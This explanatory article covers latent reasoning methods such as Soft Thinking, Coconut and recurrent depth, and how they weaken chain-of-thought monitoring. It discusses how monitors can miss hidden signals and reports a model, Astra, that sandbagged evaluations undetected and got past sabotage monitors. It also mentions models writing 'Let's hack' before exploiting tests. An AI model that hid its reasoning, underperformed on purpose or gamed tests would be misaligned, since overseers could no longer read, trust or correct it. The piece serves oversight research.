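Seddik and Fard conclude that training improves superposition, but their test supports only the narrower claim that these thoughts carry information about whether the model's answers will vary. A thought could pass the test by encoding only the question's difficulty. For 43 × 34, it might encode that the multiplication is hard without representing 1,462 or any competing answer. They have not yet measured whether different wordings of one answer produce the same thought, which is their other check on stability.

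### Evidence from larger pretrained models

The positive results for thoughts that hold several candidates come from small models on synthetic tasks. Training targets that contain several candidates, like those of Gozeten and colleagues, are hard to build for ordinary language because a program usually cannot list every useful next step in advance.

Researchers have mostly tested other things in larger pretrained models, and none of the experiments described here shows a large pretrained model keeping rival next steps in one thought and then extending more than one of them. Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters, but on pairs of successive tokens. Reinforcement learning on mixtures has worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters, but its gains can be explained without parallel reasoning. Yerram and colleagues used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters,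 as did Kim and colleagues.

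## What a monitor can read when reasoning is not in tokens

A model that reasons in vectors leaves less text for people to check. AI companies run monitors, usually other language models, to read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. A monitor can read a written step directly, but a mixture or a continuous thought needs translating into text first, and the translation may leave out those signs.

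### Why written reasoning helps oversight

The case for protecting written reasoning comes mainly from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper gives two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal what a model is doing.

Models reason in text out of both necessity and propensity. It is sometimes necessary because an ordinary transformer passes only the chosen token from its top layer back to the bottom, so a calculation with more consecutive steps than the network has layers must pass through the text at some point. Models also often write out reasoning when they don't need to. For example, some have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tests.

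Reinforcement learning for reasoning models also helps monitors because it typically rewards only the final answer, so a model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look harmless. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding the reasoning itself, even for being short or polite, could make it a less faithful guide to how the model reached its answer.

They acknowledge that the text is an incomplete record of the model's reasoning. If a model can do a task in one forward pass, harmless text is not strong evidence of safety. Even on a hard task, a model might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning. Tokens could also acquire meanings that people cannot decode, and some serious harms may need little reasoning at all. They therefore recommend monitoring as one layer of protection among several. Monitoring is still useful, since *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading chains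 of thought worked better than watching actions alone, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor.

Latent reasoning weakens the argument from necessity, which is that a model limited to a single token at each step has to write out a long calculation, where a monitor can read it. Coconut was designed to bypass that limit. Korbak and colleagues therefore list latent reasoning among the threats to monitoring, and say that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

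### What a program can log

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The record may omit the relevant information, the record may contain it in a form that nobody understands, or the monitor may misjudge a clear record. Monitoring mixtures is prone to different failures than monitoring hidden states.

| Input to the next step | Exact log | What a person can read | Main risk |
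|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen token | The token | Ordinary text | Some reasoning never leaves the forward pass |
| Mixture | Each token and its weight | Several weighted words per step | A short transcript omits the less likely words |
| Hidden state | A list of a thousand or more numbers | Nothing until someone decodes it | The decoded words may not explain the answer |

A program can log a mixture of tokens without losing information. Soft Thinking mixes at most 30 tokens, and the program that runs it calculates their weights, so it can save the tokens and weights and later rebuild the input exactly. If the method adds random noise to the vector, the program has to save the noise too. Soft Thinking's readable transcripts lose information because they print only the most probable token at each step.

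Some methods compress the model's inputs without hiding any of the reasoning text from a monitor. SuperThoughts (Xiong, Garg and colleagues) feeds back one vector for each pair of tokens, but the model has already chosen both tokens, so a program can print them and a monitor can read them as it would ordinary reasoning.

### When the top token is a fair summary

For frozen models, a transcript of the heaviest token at each step is probably close to complete. Most of their mixtures have low entropy, and when the weights are more even, the model usually continues from the heaviest token anyway. This collapse onto a single token undermines Soft Thinking as a search method but makes it easier to monitor.

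A top-token transcript would mislead readers if the model really used its mixtures. In the sign task of Gozeten and colleagues, for example, the second input for the numbers 2, 1 and 4 is an even mixture of the running totals −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the best solution passes through −3. The transcript would print only one of these totals, and if it printed 3, the reader would see a step that does not lead to the model's answer.

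Uneven weights could hide information too. For example, training might teach a model to feed back 95% "so" and 5% "hence" before it asks permission, but 95% "so" and 5% "thus" before it acts without permission. The top-token transcript would show "so" both times. A full log of the weights would preserve the difference, but a reader would have no reason to think that 5% of "thus" meant anything.

Reinforcement learning might produce such habits, because it rewards whatever inputs lead to success. So far there is little sign that it does. The models that Butt and colleagues trained on noisy mixtures did at least as well when they later wrote ordinary tokens, so they did not depend on the minor components. The model trained with SofT-GRPO gives more reason for caution. It put high weight on both "Yeah" and "No", and a top-token transcript would print only one of these opposite words.

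A replacement test could show which case applies to a given model:

1. Run the model with mixtures, save the top token at every step, and let the model write its answer.
2. Give the model the same question with the saved tokens as ordinary text in place of the mixtures, and let it answer again.
3. Compare the two answers over many problems.

If the answers rarely change when the transcript replaces the mixtures, the transcript contains what the model needed. The result needs a baseline, because a model that samples its answer may answer differently even from identical reasoning. If 10% of answers change when the model answers twice from the same mixtures, a 12% change after the replacement would be unremarkable, but a 40% change would mean that the transcript left out something important.

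A model trained on mixtures may handle plain tokens badly because their format is unfamiliar, rather than because they lack the mixtures' content. Similarly, models trained with placeholder tokens can fail without them, even though the placeholders carry no information. To check, researchers could keep every top token at its original weight and replace the minor tokens with those from another problem. If the answers stay the same after this swap but change when the mixtures are removed, the model needs the familiar format. If they change in both cases, the content of the minor tokens probably matters, although mismatched tokens could also do some damage.

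Rizvi-Martel and colleagues came close to running this test when they replaced one mixture at a time in QwQ-32B and found almost no change in the hidden states. Replacing the whole sequence would also detect small effects that build up over thousands of steps. For an agent that uses tools, researchers should compare actions as well as answers, because a model can reach the same result through permitted or forbidden actions.

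### Projecting hidden states onto words

To get words from a continuous thought, a monitor can use vocabulary projection, which passes the thought through the output head and lists the most probable tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) study this as a way to interpret latent reasoning. The method is the logit lens applied to the last layer, where the output head normally operates. The list shows what the model would probably have written if it had been made to output a token at that point.

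This can work well on simple arithmetic, and Shen, Yan and colleagues usually found the correct intermediate results among the top five tokens for CODI's thoughts. A monitor has a harder job, because the researchers knew which numbers to look for. CODI uses six thoughts, and picking one of the top five tokens for each gives 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences. An arithmetic result may also fit into a single token, whereas a plan such as "edit the test file so that the check passes" takes a sentence and may not resemble any one token. The CODI results also cover only problems that the model solved, but a monitor is most needed when something has gone wrong.

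A decoded thought may also fail to explain the answer. Even the placeholder version of GPT-2, which fed nothing back, produced decodable intermediate results. On ProsQA, projection shows the final answer at every position in a Coconut model, so a monitor could read the model's conclusion but not how the model reached it.

One remedy is to change a thought and check that the answer changes as it should if the decoding is right. In the 43 × 34 example, suppose a thought decodes to 129, the product of 43 and 3. A researcher could replace it with one that decodes to 126. If the model uses this number to find 43 × 30, it should now calculate 1,260 + 172 and answer 1,432 instead of 1,462. If it still answers 1,462, either it did not need the thought or it can reach the result another way. The check takes extra runs and a predicted answer, so it suits an investigation better than routine monitoring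 of every conversation.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes training one copy of a language model, the verbalizer, to turn a hidden state into a text explanation. Another copy, the reconstructor, learns to rebuild the hidden state from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt state closely matches the original, so an explanation that omits much of the hidden state's content should score badly.

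A text description of a vector could convey plans and intentions better than a list of single tokens. But even an accurate description may not explain the network's behavior, because the network may never use the part of the vector that the text describes. The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop wording that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a human reader. To apply the method to Coconut or CODI, researchers would have to train it on continuous thoughts, which differ from the hidden states that models produce while reading ordinary text.

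### The reports about Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model used a technique that improved its performance but would make less of its thinking visible. The technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, runs some of the network's layers more than once within a forward pass.

Recurrent depth differs from Soft Thinking and Coconut because a looped model can still choose an ordinary token at the end of the pass and read back its embedding. The other two methods avoid this step during latent reasoning. Findings about collapsing mixtures or unused continuous thoughts are therefore weak evidence about how Astra reasons.

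What the three have in common is that they can increase the number of consecutive operations between one readable token and the next. If a network has *N* layers and runs *m* of them *r* times, its depth per token is

*N* + (*r* − 1)*m*.

A 100-layer model that runs 50 of its layers twice has a depth of 150, or 1.5 times the original. A CODI model with six thoughts completes seven forward passes before it writes anything, which gives it seven times the depth of one pass. The necessity argument weakens as this depth grows, because the model can do more calculations between written tokens.

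The first reactions were harshly critical. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, said that the reported design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He accepted that the amount of recurrence seemed limited, but his biggest concern was a later model that reasoned almost entirely in vectors. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the release, quotes his reasons for concern. He had helped investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face, and the investigators had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning.

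Kahn (2026) reports similar objections in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless". Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors might adopt the technique and take it further.

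Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He wanted to prevent what he called a race into unmonitorability based on confused reporting. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper and then a researcher at OpenAI, said that the day a leading laboratory trained a large recurrent model would be one of the darkest in the current AI era, but that this had not happened. A commentator writing as xuan compared recurrent depth to stacking more layers, and said that something like 100 forward passes before each token would be more alarming.

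Pachocki's figure reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, later described the change as a minor increase in hidden serial depth. If GPT-4 is the baseline, the figure puts Astra's increase well below the sevenfold increase of a six-thought CODI model. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders cannot check the ratio or convert it into a number of layers.

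OpenAI has said less about the architecture than about its effects. Hashim (2026) notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. ("Neuralese" is a popular name for reasoning in vectors that people cannot read.) According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention recurrence. On 9 September, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

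Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper, which suggests that developers who adopt an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought should document the decision in the system card. OpenAI can reply that Astra still has a monitorable chain of thought, but outsiders could judge that reply more easily if the company described the change.

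### How much harder Astra is to monitor

OpenAI confirms that monitoring has become harder. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so it thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little written reasoning.

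Astra also has more control over how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI measures this as controllability, meaning how well a model follows instructions about its own chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes system card figures showing that, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the success rate rose from 1.7% in GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% in Astra. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated low controllability as good news. A model that cannot follow harmless instructions about its reasoning is probably also bad at disguising it.

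Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, says that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes, none of them architectural. Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without written reasoning.

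*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this account, arguing that the decline is too large to come from greater capability alone and that recurrent depth may have contributed. The size of the decline is uncertain. Without written reasoning, the longest tasks Astra can complete half the time probably take humans 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which gives a full range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found Astra far above earlier GPT models on this measure, but warned that the model might have seen some of the test problems in training.

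### OpenAI's study of the causes

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data may each affect two proxies for monitorability: a model's capability without a chain of thought and its controllability.

The proxies match the two reasons Korbak and colleagues give. As a model becomes more capable without written steps, fewer tasks require it to write them out. As controllability rises, the model is better able to override its habit of reasoning openly.

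The study finds that some architectural changes, and lower perplexity in the base model, improve reasoning without written steps. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For *n* tokens it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives 0.125 has a perplexity of 8. A link with unwritten reasoning makes sense, because some text is hard to predict without working something out. To predict what follows "43 × 34 =", a model has to find the product within one forward pass.

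Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. Korbak had reported in September that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

These findings partly support both sides of the September dispute. The perplexity result supports Pachocki's view that monitoring would get harder even without a change of architecture, and the architecture result supports the critics' view that design choices can add to the problem. Neither result establishes how much recurrence contributed to Astra's decline. That would require comparing otherwise similar models with and without recurrence.

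Other work is consistent with this. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly correlated, and asks all leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their models. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

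Tests of "unwritten" reasoning need to count reasoning in mixtures or continuous thoughts as unwritten. If testers forbid written steps but allow six continuous thoughts, the score includes whatever the model does in those thoughts. That is the right measure for oversight, because a monitor can't read them either. Testing the same model with the thoughts disabled would show how much of the score comes from them.

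### Whether developers should avoid latent reasoning

One reason to avoid neuralese, according to *What is neuralese?*, is that if the step that feeds back into the model is no longer in English, people can judge the model's safety only by its behaviour. Alex Mallen, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, adds that the move away from English might be hard to reverse. Models that reason privately for long periods could develop concepts that people don't share, and companies would then lose a lot by returning to models that think in words.

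Competition strengthens this argument, because a company that keeps its model's reasoning readable bears any loss in performance itself but shares the benefits of better oversight with others. Korbak and his colleague Jasmine Wang therefore called on laboratories to commit jointly to avoiding the most opaque designs.

*Neuralese is actually probably good for alignment* argues that latent reasoning has an advantage because training can differentiate through vectors, calculating how a small change in each thought would affect the result. Choosing a token interrupts this calculation. A commenter replies that a latent model still makes an all-or-nothing choice about whether to think for another step, and that standard training objectives already provide a usable signal for written tokens. The reply weakens the claimed advantage, and thoughts that are easier to train are not necessarily easier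 for a monitor to read.

Korbak and colleagues themselves raise a more persuasive objection to a strict ban. An unconditional promise to preserve today's chains of thought could rule out better safety methods, such as some ways of supervising the reasoning directly. Written reasoning may also become less informative regardless of what developers do about latent methods. *Monitorability Is Trainable* found that explicit training can improve monitorability, which might slow this decline, but it leaves open whether the gains survive further training and deliberate evasion. Pachocki wants monitors that combine written reasoning with direct access to the network's internal states, which would help with continuous thoughts too.

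Developers currently give up little, mainly speed, by avoiding methods that feed back mixtures or continuous thoughts. Soft Thinking has shown no reliable gain in accuracy on frozen models, and CODI falls well short of written reasoning in larger models and on longer solutions. Recurrent depth is harder to give up because it reportedly improved a leading model and, as Hashim notes, gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

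Any shared rule would have to define what it limits. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, favours agreed bounds on monitorability. OpenAI has said it will not accept further loss of monitorability beyond some limit without new ways to demonstrate that a model is aligned, but *Astra is hard to monitor* criticises the promise as vague. A bound on how often monitors miss misbehaviour would cover every cause of declining monitorability, including better pretraining, but it would depend on tests that a capable model might learn to recognise. An auditor with access to the architecture could more easily check a bound on the depth of computation between readable tokens. This bound would count continuous thoughts as unreadable unless someone could decode them reliably. Mixtures would need a test such as the top-token replacement to decide whether the printed words should count as readable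 reasoning.
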